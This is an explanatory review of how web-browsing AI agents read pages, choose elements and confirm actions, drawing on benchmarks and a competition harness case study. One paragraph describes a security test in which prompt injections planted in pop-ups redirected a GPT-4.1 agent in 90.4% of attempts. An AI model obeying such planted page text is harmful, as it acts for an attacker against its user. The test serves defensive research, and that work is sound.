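4. The program compares every keyword with the text and attributes of every remaining element. For each match, it adds *w* × *α* × *β* to the element's score. The factor *α* is highest for an exact match, then falls for a phrase, a single word and an approximate match. The factor *β* is highest for visible text, lower for descriptive attributes such as `aria-label`, and lowest for technical ones such as `class`.
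5. The program ranks the elements by score and keeps the top 20.
6. A final model chooses one of the 20 and the action to take.

Suppose the sub-task on the ticket page is to search for trains, and the keywords are "search" with weight 3 and "trains" with weight 2. Let *α* be 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a match on a single word, and let *β* be 1 for visible text and 0.3 for a class. The button labelled "Search" scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, while a link reading "Trains to the airport" scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the button showed only a magnifying glass and had the class "search icon", it would score 3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and would drop out of the top 20 on a page with enough links about trains.

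Zhang and colleagues tested the method on recorded pages, giving it a correct sub-task each time. A small model they had trained chose the right element 46.8% of the time from the full HTML and 88.28% of the time from the pruned list. The right element was among the 20 in about 97% of cases with keywords from their trained model, but in 85.56% with keywords from GPT-4o, which they had not trained for this. Pruning with GPT-4o's keywords therefore removed the right element in about one case in seven.

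The benefit was smaller on live sites. Adding the filter raised GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on a small set of tasks from 26.3% to 31.6%, but left the stronger GPT-4o at 42.1%.

### The same model with different formats

In the most informative comparison, strong models did better with more of the page. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, ran 330 WorkArena tasks, changing only what each model received. Measured with GPT-5.1, the accessibility tree averaged 6,720 tokens, the HTML 56,653, and the tree with a screenshot 7,446. These are some of the success rates:

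| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (large thinking budget) | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (high reasoning effort) | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |

HTML helped the stronger models and hurt most of the weaker ones. Reasoning effort mattered too. At low effort, GPT-5.1 gained 8.8 points from HTML, about half its gain at high effort. The pattern held when the tree and the HTML had the same layout, a test of whether the models were just responding to familiar formatting.

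Nearly all of GPT-5.1's gain came from tasks that involved filtering and sorting lists. It did slightly worse on forms when given HTML. The HTML in this experiment included style information about which elements lay on top of others, and clicks that landed on a covering element became less common for every model examined. The researchers suspect that the stronger models used this information to avoid covered elements, but they didn't test this by removing it. The weaker gpt-oss-20b referred to nonexistent elements more often with the longer input.

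In the same experiment, giving GPT-5.1 the trees from the previous nine steps raised its success rate from 55.8% to 58.8% and increased its input to 39,011 tokens. Sending only the changes between steps gave the same success rate with 13,670 tokens.

These results come from one website, with tasks of at most 15 steps, and the models selected elements by number instead of by position. The results could differ on other sites. Still, they are evidence against the common assumption that a shorter page is easier for a model to use. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, when *AgentOccam* reached 43.1% on WebArena with GPT-4 Turbo, but by 2026 it held mainly for weaker models and tight budgets.

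### How pruning goes wrong

A pruning method has to predict what the agent will need, often from little more than the wording of the task. Enomoto and colleagues compared 11 methods and found that those based on matching text could miss a control that shared no word with the task. Methods that used a language model to choose the elements kept more of what the agent needed, but they were slow. On WorkArena, Prune4Web took about 28 seconds per page and FocusAgent about 106 seconds. The researchers had adapted FocusAgent to process full HTML with a very large model, so their version needs much more computation than the original. Fixed programs took well under a second.

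The best compromise was a pruning program optimised separately for each benchmark. On WorkArena, it cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, but the agent kept only 84% of the successes it had with the full page. On WebLinx, it kept 89%.

In its original form, *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) numbers the lines of the accessibility tree and has a small language model list the ranges worth keeping. The harness then replaces the rest with a note of how many lines it removed. With GPT-5-mini as the filter and GPT-4.1 as the agent, this removed 61% of the tokens on WorkArena and lowered the total cost from $55.60 to $38.10. The success rate barely changed, at 53.2% compared with 53.6% without the filter.

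Other combinations did worse. With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 56.7% to 52.7% on WorkArena and from 44.6% to 39.9% on WebArena. Each score has a standard error of around 2.5 points, so the drops are only suggestive, but Kerboua and colleagues traced most of Claude's failures to the filter keeping too little of the page. The filter's instructions also mattered. On 114 tasks from WebArena's forum, the agent succeeded in 52.6% when the instructions were to keep a line if in doubt, and in 39.5% when they were only to pick relevant lines.

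The clearest case of harm came from a security test in which Kerboua and colleagues added pop-ups containing prompt injections, text that an attacker plants on a page to redirect the agent. Without the filter, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 90.4% of attempts. A version of FocusAgent with an added warning about attacks removed the pop-up from the model's input and cut the attack's success rate to 1.0%. But the pop-up stayed open on the page and blocked everything behind it, and the agent could no longer see the close button, which also contained the planted text. The agent completed only 2.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% without an attack.

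### Pages that resist parsing

Some controls aren't marked as controls in the HTML. A developer can build the ticket page's Search button from a `div`, a generic container, by styling it to look like a button and attaching a script that responds to clicks. In the HTML it is a box containing the word "Search", and without an explicit role it won't appear as a button in the accessibility tree. The second step of Prune4Web would discard it and attach its text to a neighbouring control. A harness can look for indirect signs, such as a style that turns the pointer into a hand, but not every clickable element has one.

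Missing labels cause similar trouble. Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, reports that even well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons for opening calendars and dropdowns. Some pages also put help text at the end of the HTML, with no link to the field it describes. Labels can also be ambiguous, as when every form on a page has a button called "Submit". In *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi added nearby headings and form labels to the descriptions their website-testing tool used to find elements. Failures to find an element fell from 30% to about 10%.

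Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, tested how much a site's own code matters. They built two versions of a shop with the same products and prices, one ordinary and one with clearer labels, explicit identifiers and structured product data. They ran three models on five tasks, for a total of 300 runs. Agents fully completed 49.3% of the runs on the ordinary version and 89.3% on the improved one, with the largest gains in extracting and comparing product details. The improved version also had some extra product information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

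Shadow DOM and iframes can hide elements from a tool that extracts text from the page's DOM, even when those elements are visible on the screen. Pasupuleti and colleagues attribute 23% of their tool's remaining failures to shadow DOM and iframe boundaries. That is roughly three cases, because the tool failed in only about a dozen of 176 scenarios. They note that workarounds exist but that they had not built them. Schiepanski and Piël point out that a screenshot includes the contents of an iframe from another site. A harness that controls the browser from outside can get those contents as text by requesting the embedded page's DOM separately, but it then has to join the two DOMs and record which page each element belongs to.

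A canvas is an area where a script paints pixels directly. Vardanyan lists Google Sheets, Figma and Canva among the applications that depend on it. The DOM contains an element for the canvas but none for the cells or buttons painted on it, so the agent has to work from an image unless the application supplies a separate text version.

A site can make the text on the screen differ from the text in the DOM by supplying its own font, for example one that draws the character 3 as a 7. A person then sees a fare of £47, while the DOM and the accessibility tree contain £43. Some sites do this to stop programs from copying their prices. An agent that reads the DOM gets the wrong fare with no sign of an error, whereas one that uses a screenshot gets the right fare.

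Screenshots have the opposite weakness, because they depend on how a page looks. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs from different periods of the web, keeping the tasks and data the same. Among the open-source models tested, agents that relied on images were more vulnerable to design changes. Text-based agents coped better, but training them on a single version made them vulnerable too.

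In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the code and the appearance of ten purpose-built websites separately. To alter the code, they split text into fragments, added hidden decoy elements and lightly encoded some of the content. To alter the appearance, they resized, rotated and moved elements. Eight models received both the HTML and screenshots. Altering the code lowered the share of checkpoints they passed by 2 to 6 percentage points, and altering the appearance lowered it by 4 to 14. The drop was larger for appearance in every model. However, the two kinds of change may not have been equally severe, and a model that could not use the altered code could still use the screenshot. People passed every checkpoint in both conditions.

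## Choosing what to click

Once an agent has decided to press Search, the model has to identify the button in a form the harness can turn into a click. This step, called grounding, was a serious weakness of the first screenshot-based agents. By late 2026 the strongest models seldom missed a clearly named control on an ordinary page. They could still choose the wrong one when several controls looked alike, or when a label in the page's code did not match what was on the screen.

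### Four ways to identify a button

Suppose the agent has filled in the train-ticket form and only needs to press Search. The top of the page has a magnifying-glass button that searches the whole site, and its name in the accessibility tree is also "Search".

The simplest method is to choose a number from a list:

```
[1] button "Search"
[2] textbox "To" value="Newbury"
[3] combobox "Passengers" value="2"
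[4] textbox "Date" value="14 March"
[5] button "Search"
```

The right reply is 5, but entries 1 and 5 are worded identically, so the model can tell them apart only by their order. The numbers also change when the page does. The form's button was number 8 while the three station suggestions were open, and a model that copies that number from its history will point to an element that no longer exists.

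The model can instead write a selector, an expression that describes an element by its properties in the DOM. A selector for "a button named Search" matches both buttons, and a harness that takes the first match will click the magnifying glass. The selector `form button`, meaning any button inside a form, selects the right one on this page. It would fail if the developer added a calendar button beside the date field, because that button would match first.

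A third method is to rank the candidates, as some pruning programs do, and let the language model choose among the highest-ranked ones. If the ranking depends on the wording of the whole task, links such as "Cheap trains to Newbury" can push the Search button off the list.

With pixel coordinates, the model looks at a screenshot and replies with a position, such as 640 pixels across and 412 down. This works even on a canvas, and the model can tell the two buttons apart by sight. But if it aims 30 pixels too high, it may open the calendar. The harness can also click in the wrong place when the model has aimed well. Han found that an agent missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, but came within 5 pixels of each once the harness scaled the positions correctly.

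Many agents combine these methods. According to web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, current agents take a list of controls from the DOM and accessibility tree, then check it against a screenshot to see how the controls are laid out and grouped.

### SeeAct: the right action without its target

The difficulty became clear in early 2024, when Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested an agent called SeeAct. It used GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model at the time, and divided each step in two. GPT-4V first looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, for example clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. It then had to connect that description to an element, for which the researchers tried three methods:

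- **Attributes.** GPT-4V gave the element's text and type, "Find Your Truck" and "button", and a program searched the DOM for a match. If it found several, GPT-4V chose one.
- **Choices.** A small trained model ranked the page's elements. GPT-4V chose from the top 50, which it received as HTML in groups of 17, with the option of answering "none".
- **Labelled screenshot.** GPT-4V chose among the ranked elements by their labels on the screenshot.

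For comparison, people read GPT-4V's descriptions and picked out the matching elements. The table gives the percentage of correct steps on recorded pages from Mind2Web, using 30 tasks from each of three sets. The sets differed in how closely they resembled the ranking model's training data.

| Method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
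| Labelled screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-4V could often describe the right action but not locate its target. Searching by attributes did badly partly because many elements contain no text, or have their text in a neighbouring element. For labelled screenshots, Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps where GPT-4V described the action correctly but chose the wrong element. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and GPT-4V made up a label instead of answering that there was none. In the other 46%, it found the right box but matched it with the wrong label.

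On live websites, SeeAct completed 51.1% of 90 tasks when a person located the elements, and 37.8% when GPT-4V chose from the list. The gap was 12 tasks overall and was larger on longer tasks. Some of it may reflect human judgement, since a person can work out the sensible target from a vague description. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that many newer agents, except Operator, still did no better than SeeAct on live sites.

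### Whether planning or grounding is the bottleneck

The SeeAct results only partly support the paper's title, which implies that a model like GPT-4V would be a capable agent if it could find its targets. The share of correct steps was 20 to 32 percentage points lower when the model located the element itself, a task called grounding, than when a person did. But 35% to 38% of steps were still wrong when a person located the element. Those errors came from planning, meaning the choice of what to do next, or from the way the test scored that choice.

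Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues at IBM argued in *From Grounding to Planning* (2024) that planning was the larger problem. They took 1,000 steps from Mind2Web and discarded those where the target had no name or shared its name with another element. For each of the remaining 777, they told the agent exactly which element to use, in effect "click Search". The agent found the right element in 90.4% of cases. About half of the errors came from the data, including vague instructions such as "Click on 5".

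The researchers then took the 703 steps that the agent had grounded correctly and gave it only the overall task, so it had to work out the next action itself. Its accuracy fell to 49.1%, partly because ranking put the right element among the agent's 30 candidates only about 83% of the time. When the researchers made sure the right element was on the list, accuracy was 62.3% with 30 candidates and 86% with two.

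The experiment shows that GPT-4o often chose the wrong next step, but it makes grounding look easier than it is. Shlomov and colleagues removed duplicate names, and with them some of the hardest cases. Their instructions also used the element's name as recorded from the page, whereas SeeAct had to match GPT-4V's own description to an element. The planning test accepted only the action that one person had recorded, so an agent that filled in the date before the station would be marked wrong, although either order works. SeeAct's results suggest how much this can matter. With a person locating the elements, it got every step right in 13.3% of the recorded tasks, but it completed 51.1% of largely the same tasks on live sites, where it could take another route or correct a mistake.

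*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) scored each stage of a modified SeeAct agent on 490 recorded actions. It counted some alternatives to those actions as correct, such as choosing a shoe's size before its colour. The agent divides each page into sections, proposes an action or none for each, and then picks one of the proposals. With GPT-4o, the proposed action was correct 70.2% of the time after planning, 62.9% after grounding and 54.3% after the final choice. Accuracy therefore fell by about 30 points in planning, 7 in grounding and 9 in the final choice.

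Röder and colleagues identified planning and the final choice as the bottlenecks. SeeAct's design causes part of the problem with the final choice. The model considers each section of the page without seeing the others, so it tends to propose a plausible click even where it should do nothing. Giving the model a fixed list of elements for each section raised accuracy after grounding to 69.6%. But it then proposed an average of 3.9 competing actions per page, up from 2.5, and its final accuracy fell to 51.0%.

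*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It separated high-level planning from low-level execution and found that execution was the main bottleneck. The main errors were choosing elements that didn't exist or that resembled the right one, and losing track of progress, which led agents to repeat actions. But losing track of progress isn't a grounding error as Shlomov and colleagues use the term, since an agent can locate the right button and still press it twice. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how each study separates planning from execution.

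### How accurately models aim in 2026

These studies predate the strongest models of late 2026. Newer evidence on grounding comes mostly from tests that give a model a screenshot and an instruction, then check whether the point it chooses falls on the target. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro is harder because it uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where controls are small and close together.

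Three papers from the autumn of 2026 report results on both: *Seg2Click* (2026), *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026).

| System | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| *Seg2Click* | 94.1% | 55.2% |
| *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* | 94.3% | 75.9% |
| *GroundAnything* | 95.6% | 76.0% |

The highest published ScreenSpot-Pro score listed in *MHVF* (2026) is 87.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved it using a method that crops the screenshot in stages to enlarge the area around the target. In the same comparison, several systems built on OS-Atlas-7B, an older and much smaller model, scored between 31% and 50%. Small targets also account for part of the difference between models of the same family. In *Seg2Click*, increasing the model's size from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score by about 11 points, with the largest gains on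 icons and small targets.

ScreenSpot-V2 is the closer of the two to ordinary web pages, though its overall score also covers phone and desktop applications. A method that scores 95.6% still misses about one target in 23. These tests also specify the target in advance, and some kinds of description are harder to follow than others. UI-Vision, a desktop software test, includes instructions that identify a control by its function or position. The method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* scored 44.7% on UI-Vision, although the density of the screens may explain some of the errors.

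The office tests by Artificial Analysis, in which several models lost no points to clicking, are better evidence about whole tasks. For the strongest models, finding a known target on a familiar screen no longer seems to be the main bottleneck, and on this point Shlomov and colleagues' conclusion has held up better than SeeAct's. These models could still make the errors Aghzal and colleagues describe on unfamiliar sites, where the agent must choose between similar controls without knowing what each does.

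### Repeated buttons and icons without text

The results page for the train search might list six trains, each with a button named "Select". To choose the cheapest, the agent has to connect each button with the fare beside it. A screenshot shows which fare is next to which button, and the accessibility tree may group them, but a bare list of buttons contains six identical entries. Zheng and colleagues tried labelled screenshots partly for this reason. The labels distinguished the buttons but introduced the matching errors described above.

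Shlomov and colleagues left out duplicates on the grounds that a person couldn't tell them apart by name either. That is true if the person is told only to "click Select", but someone buying a ticket would look at the fares. In practice the agent writes its own instruction, which must include enough context, such as "the Select button beside the £12 fare", for the grounding step to succeed.

Methods that depend on text have trouble with icons. Shlomov and colleagues located elements with 70.2% accuracy using image analysis and text recognition, and with 90.4% accuracy when they combined GPT-4o's view of the page with information from the DOM. Text recognition can't identify a magnifying-glass icon, and an image of the page doesn't include the role or name a developer has given the icon. If the developer hasn't provided a role or name, the agent may be unable to complete its task, according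 to Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents*.

Designers often put an advertisement's entire message in an image. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) found that agents ignored purely visual invitations to click, and clicked banners only when the banners also had a button overlay or a hidden text label. If an agent likewise ignores a "Continue" button that is only an image, it can't finish its task.

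### Labels that contradict appearance

Developers can name a control for screen readers with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that supply roles, names and states. An ARIA label replaces the button's visible text in the accessibility tree, so the two can disagree:

```html
<button aria-label="Clear form">Search</button>
```

This button is labeled "Search" on the screen but named "Clear form" in the accessibility tree. An agent that works only from the tree would avoid it and might look for another button, while one that works only from screenshots would click it because they don't show the conflicting name.

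ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, uses ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages, according to OpenAI guidance quoted by Roselli (2025) in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*. OpenAI advises site owners to add descriptive labels, which help only if they are accurate.

*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes research by MERJ, a web consultancy, that began in November 2025 with 100 purpose-built tests and then moved to live pages. The team ran several models repeatedly, setting the task and starting each session but letting the agent choose its own steps. It recorded what the agent did, whether the intended change took place, and where the sequence failed.

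In one test, MERJ gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 of its runs. Occasional misclicks are unlikely to explain such a consistent result, which suggests that the agent relied on the label even though the visible text contradicted it. The test shows that a wrong label can override what is on the screen, but not how often this happens on real sites, where few developers would mislabel a Save button on purpose. The result also comes from only one agent, and Zecchini cautions that a scenario that failed in December 2025 might pass with a newer model. MERJ has a commercial interest in the findings because it offers this kind of monitoring to site owners.

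Mismatches also arise by accident, for example when a developer changes a button's text and forgets its ARIA label. Automated checks can find many of them. Fiers (2026) announced in *Find Label in Name issues in every scan with Axe-core 4.14.0* that Deque's accessibility checker now reports every control whose name in the code doesn't contain its visible label. The check would flag the Search button above, but it only helps if the site's owner runs it and fixes the mismatch. Otherwise the agent has to notice the conflict itself, and it can do so only if it receives both the ARIA label and the picture.

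## Making the action land and reporting its effect

Once the model has chosen the right Search button, the harness still has to press it and find out what happened. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a single reply contains three requests: click at the point (640, 60), type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot. The harness carries them out in order and returns a result for each. If the click misses the search box, the harness types the words anyway, and the model can't detect the miss until it receives the screenshot.

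### The checks before a click

An automation library can catch many bad clicks before they happen. When a program asks Playwright to click an element, the library makes sure that the program's description matches exactly one element. It then waits until four conditions hold:

- The element is visible, meaning that it takes up some space and its style doesn't hide it. A fully transparent element still counts.
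- It is still, meaning that its position and size have stayed the same for at least two consecutive frames of animation.
- It is enabled. A button, dropdown or field fails this check if it has the `disabled` property.
- It would receive the click, meaning that nothing else lies on top of it at that point.

Playwright's *Actions* adds that the library scrolls the element into view and tries again if a script removes it from the DOM in the meantime. If the conditions don't all hold within a time limit, the click fails with an error. On the ticket page, the open list of stations covers the passenger box, so trying to click the box would produce an error that the harness can pass to the model.

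The checks have gaps. The third covers only standard controls, so a greyed-out button built from a `div` passes even though clicking it does nothing. A field must be visible, enabled and editable before it can be filled in, but another element can be covering it. Pressing a key involves no checks. A programmer can also force a click, which skips the test for covering elements.

A click at given coordinates gets none of this protection, and Playwright's *Mouse* lists no checks for it. If an agent working from screenshots clicks where the passenger box should be, it may select a station instead, and the browser won't report an error. Such an agent depends on its harness to place the click correctly and detect its effect.

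### One model, four scores

The most detailed account of how a harness can fail at this comes from WebFovea, a screenshot-based agent that finished second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026. Han, an independent researcher, started from the organisers' template, a harness written for another model, UI-TARS 1.5, and used Claude Opus 4.6 in all four submissions. The competition used the format of the benchmark's third protocol, which requires a correct answer. The organisers ran each submission on 100 hidden tasks and gave the team only a total score.

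| Submission | Score out of 100 | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31 | Corrected click positions; new actions for dropdowns and hovering |
| 31 August | 41 | Searching for text on the page; going back; better distribution of tasks |
| 1 September | 46 | Removal of stray tokens; more reliable text entry |
| 2 September | 57 | Clicks inside iframes; up to 80 steps per task; retries when a call to the model fails |

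The model stayed the same, so the 26-point rise came from changes to the harness, apart from variation between runs on live sites. A score near 50 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so the overall rise is too large to be chance, but the step from 41 to 46 could be chance.

Each submission combined several changes, some of which had little to do with clicking. The first run finished only 79 tasks before reaching its time limit. Han estimates that about 7 of the 10 points gained in the second run came from finishing more tasks, and about 3 from answering more accurately.

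The official scores also don't measure the effect of the largest repair, which fixed the click positions, because the first submission already included it. Han never submitted the original template, which solved none of 10 tasks in a local test with the same model.

### Clicks at three-quarters of the distance

The template sent the model a screenshot 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, but the service running the model first shrank the image to about 1440 by 810. The model gave positions on the smaller image, and the harness applied them to the full-sized page without rescaling them.

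On the film site IMDb, for example, the model wanted to click "Movie", which it located at (284, 396). The page is 1920 ÷ 1440 = 4/3 as wide as the image and 1080 ÷ 810 = 4/3 as high, so the harness has to multiply both numbers by 4/3:

- Across: 284 × 4/3 ≈ 379
- Down: 396 × 4/3 = 528

The click should land at (379, 528). Without the scaling, it lands 95 pixels too far left and 132 too high, about 163 pixels from the target.

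A click whose coordinates have not been scaled lands three-quarters of the way from the top left corner of the window to its target. The error grows with distance from that corner. Close to it, a click meant for a large button may still work, so the fault can look like occasional mistakes by the model. No unscaled click can reach the right-hand quarter or the bottom quarter of the window, which together make up 44% of its area.

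Han found the fault by noticing that none of the 1,312 clicks in an early run had landed in that region. A test image with six markers at known positions then confirmed that the service was shrinking the screenshots. In the repaired version, the harness shrinks each screenshot itself and scales the model's answer back up.

The version with this fix solved 20 of 24 development tasks, including all 8 that the earlier version had solved. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. If the new version had been no better, all 12 changed results would have gone the same way only about once in 2,000 trials. The new version included other changes, but Han credits the scaling with most of the gain, because misplaced clicks had kept tasks going until they reached the step limit. The earlier version also had the advantage of being able to jump straight to web addresses, which the competition's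 rules didn't allow.

This fault also occurs outside that template. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) identifies the mismatch between image and coordinates as the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. Image size limits also differ between models. The service shrinks a 1920 by 1080 screenshot for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, so the two models need different scaling factors. On some Macs, screenshots also have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate grid the browser uses for clicks.

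Even a developer who knows that screenshots are shrunk can get the new size wrong. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the standard resolution tier limits both the longer side of an image, to 1,568 pixels, and the number of 28-pixel squares needed to cover it. Together, these limits reduce a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819. A harness that accounted for only the first limit would assume a size of 1568 by 882 and place a click meant for the right-hand edge about 137 pixels too far left.

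According to the same documentation, developers can make the fault visible by asking the service to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. The service automatically rejects oversized screenshots returned through Anthropic's own computer-use and browser-use tools.

### Stray text and missing key presses

WebFovea's model replied in ordinary text, and the harness had to extract an action from it. In 15 of 305 local attempts (4.9%), the model added control markers, which are codes that chat systems use to show where a message ends. The harness treated these markers as part of the text to enter and typed them into the page.

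In one attempt, the agent was looking for a consumer price figure on a statistics portal. The site searched for the words and the marker together and found nothing. The model worked out what was wrong, but the harness kept including the model's earlier replies in the history, and the model went on producing the marker until it had used all 40 steps.

Of the 13 affected attempts that Han could score, only one succeeded (7.7%), compared with 41.7% of the rest. The markers may not account for the whole difference, since long, difficult attempts also give the model more chances to produce one. Han ran the repair on 7,705 recorded steps, and it changed all 551 that contained stray text and none of the others.

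The model also sometimes invented the rest of an attempt in one reply, including the website's responses and a final answer. Once, the harness accepted such an answer at the first step, before the agent had seen any data. The harness now keeps only the first action in each reply.

Another fault was that the template told the model to end typed text with a line break to submit it, but the code that did the typing never pressed Enter. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions, or 22%. In the next screenshot, the model would see its text in the box and no results, with no sign that Enter was never pressed.

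Han expects that structured requests, like those in Anthropic's example, would prevent most faults in interpreting replies. Structured requests wouldn't have helped with the missing Enter, because the harness had interpreted that request correctly.

### Clicks inside iframes and the problem of detecting change

Some charts and document viewers inside iframes did not respond to WebFovea's clicks. Han tested this using a script without a model. Three ordinary clicks on an iframe near the bottom of the window had no effect, but a click event fired directly on an element inside the iframe worked.

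The harness now tries an ordinary click first. If the click lands in an iframe and nothing changes, the harness fires a sequence of mouse events inside the iframe. Sites can tell these events from real ones, so the method doesn't work everywhere. Han excludes CAPTCHAs because the events had no effect on them in tests and bot detectors look for such events.

This repair depends on knowing whether a click changed anything. WebFovea records a short summary of the DOM before and after each action: the address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position, and the element with keyboard focus. Comparing screenshots pixel by pixel would be unreliable, because a clock or a rotating banner would count as a change. If the two DOM summaries match, the model receives a note that there was no detectable change, with the name of the element under the click and whether it is clickable.

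At first the summary covered only the main page. When a click changed something inside an iframe, the harness reported "no detectable change", and the model abandoned an action that had worked. Han added a summary of the iframe, but then had to make the harness ignore keyboard focus moving into it, since any click there would move the focus. The harness also didn't notice when one chart label replaced another of the same length, so for charts and hovering it now compares the text itself. It still can't detect changes to a canvas or an image that don't alter the DOM.

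The detection and the repair worked together on a dashboard of political data, where the agent had to select Bolivia from a list inside an iframe. Its first click did nothing. After the second click, the harness found no change in the iframe and fired the events inside it, and the dashboard switched to Bolivia. The agent finished the task in 25 steps. No earlier version had solved it, though this is only one task.

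An agent may repeat an action that has already gone through if it is wrongly told that nothing changed, or base its next steps on something that never happened if it is wrongly told that the action succeeded.

### Telling the model was not enough

Han tested whether accurate notes would stop an agent from repeating useless actions on 10 tasks where it had been stuck. The notes rescued none of the tasks, and the agent used 400 steps in total, the same as before. The model acknowledged the notes in its written reasoning and then repeated the action.

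A rule that ended a task after six steps without a change didn't help either. It stopped one attempt that would otherwise have succeeded and saved none. Han then limited particular actions, for example to two page reloads per task, and made the harness refuse any beyond the limit and explain why.

Han's results suggest that some models need to learn how to use feedback, in addition to receiving it. In *BrowserForge* (2026), the most common failure, at 29%, was an agent clicking the same point at least four times while nothing changed. The paper gives a common diagnosis, that the agent lacked a feedback signal rather than a skill. Han's model had that signal and still repeated itself, though this was only one model on 10 tasks, selected because the agent was already stuck on them.

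Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, tried to train that skill into small models that operate phone apps. At each step, their model, VeriGUI, predicts what its action will do, and at the next step it judges whether the screen matches the prediction. Part of the training data pairs an unchanged screen with a history that records an action as having just taken place. The model earns 1 point for a correct judgement and loses 2 for reporting success after a failure.

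Training on successful examples alone made the smaller version worse at recovering from failures. The share of failures after which it chose a correct next action fell from 35.0% to 29.7%. That share rose to 45.5% when failures made up 30% of the training examples, and further training with rewards raised it to 51.1%.

Noticing a failure and repairing it turned out to be separate abilities. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in 11.0% of cases and chose a correct alternative in 21.9%. The larger VeriGUI model repeated the failed action more often, in 15.6% of cases, but chose a correct alternative in 52.5%. GPT-5.1 may have been at a disadvantage because it also had trouble locating targets in the study's ordinary steps. The test covers only failed actions that leave the screen unchanged, so it excludes clicks that open the wrong page.

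A harness can force a change of method instead. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for desktop tasks that makes an agent switch methods, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut, when it repeats an action without visible effect. This rule nearly halved the wasted steps of models prone to repetition. But removing the rule lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate only from 71.67% to 71.63%, so the benefit depends on the model.

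What the harness reports about an action may matter too. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task with different harnesses. The decisive difference was usually whether the harness returned a failure in a form the model could use. In one pair, the image editor GIMP froze in both runs. One harness stopped waiting and returned an error, and the model recovered, while the other waited without limit and returned nothing. These runs involved command-line work, where an error message often identifies what failed, whereas a report that a click changed nothing gives the model much less information.

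### How much of the failure comes from the harness

Similar faults appear in other widely used software. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, built a desktop application that records every key press and mouse action it receives, then compared this record with the input they had sent. Of 94 kinds of input sent through common remote-control tools, 11 arrived wrongly. For instance, a "<" became a ">", and accented letters disappeared. After they repaired the software, all 94 worked in each of five repetitions.

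They also found that some harnesses did not correctly carry out the models' commands. When Google's Gemini issued a command to scroll down, its harness scrolled up. The harness for Qwen3.5 carried out the first of several commands and silently dropped the rest. In a screen recording, either fault could look like the model's mistake.

Even when neither harness has an obvious fault, which one works better can depend on the model's settings. On a set of desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.6% through OpenAI's Codex harness and 61.8% through a direct connection when the model used little reasoning. With medium reasoning, it scored 67.6% through Codex and 75.6% through the direct connection.

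But the model usually matters more than the harness. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tested 12 models with the same harness, and their scores spanned 16.8 percentage points. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved scores by 4.9 to 7.2 points. Trouble operating the screen accounted for only 4% of classifiable failures. On WebRetriever's own leaderboard, which Han reproduces, Anthropic's computer-use agent scored 16% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 47% with Claude 4.8 Opus.

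These results are compatible with WebFovea's rise of 26 points, because *Agents' Last Exam* compared established harnesses, whereas Han started from a template built for a different model. A serious fault can make a strong model nearly useless, but once a developer has repaired it, further changes to the harness tend to bring smaller gains. Some of Han's repairs, including the scaling and the removal of stray tokens, address problems specific to Claude Opus 4.6 and the service that ran it, so they may not help other models. The evidence for individual repairs comes from sets of only 1 to 24 tasks.

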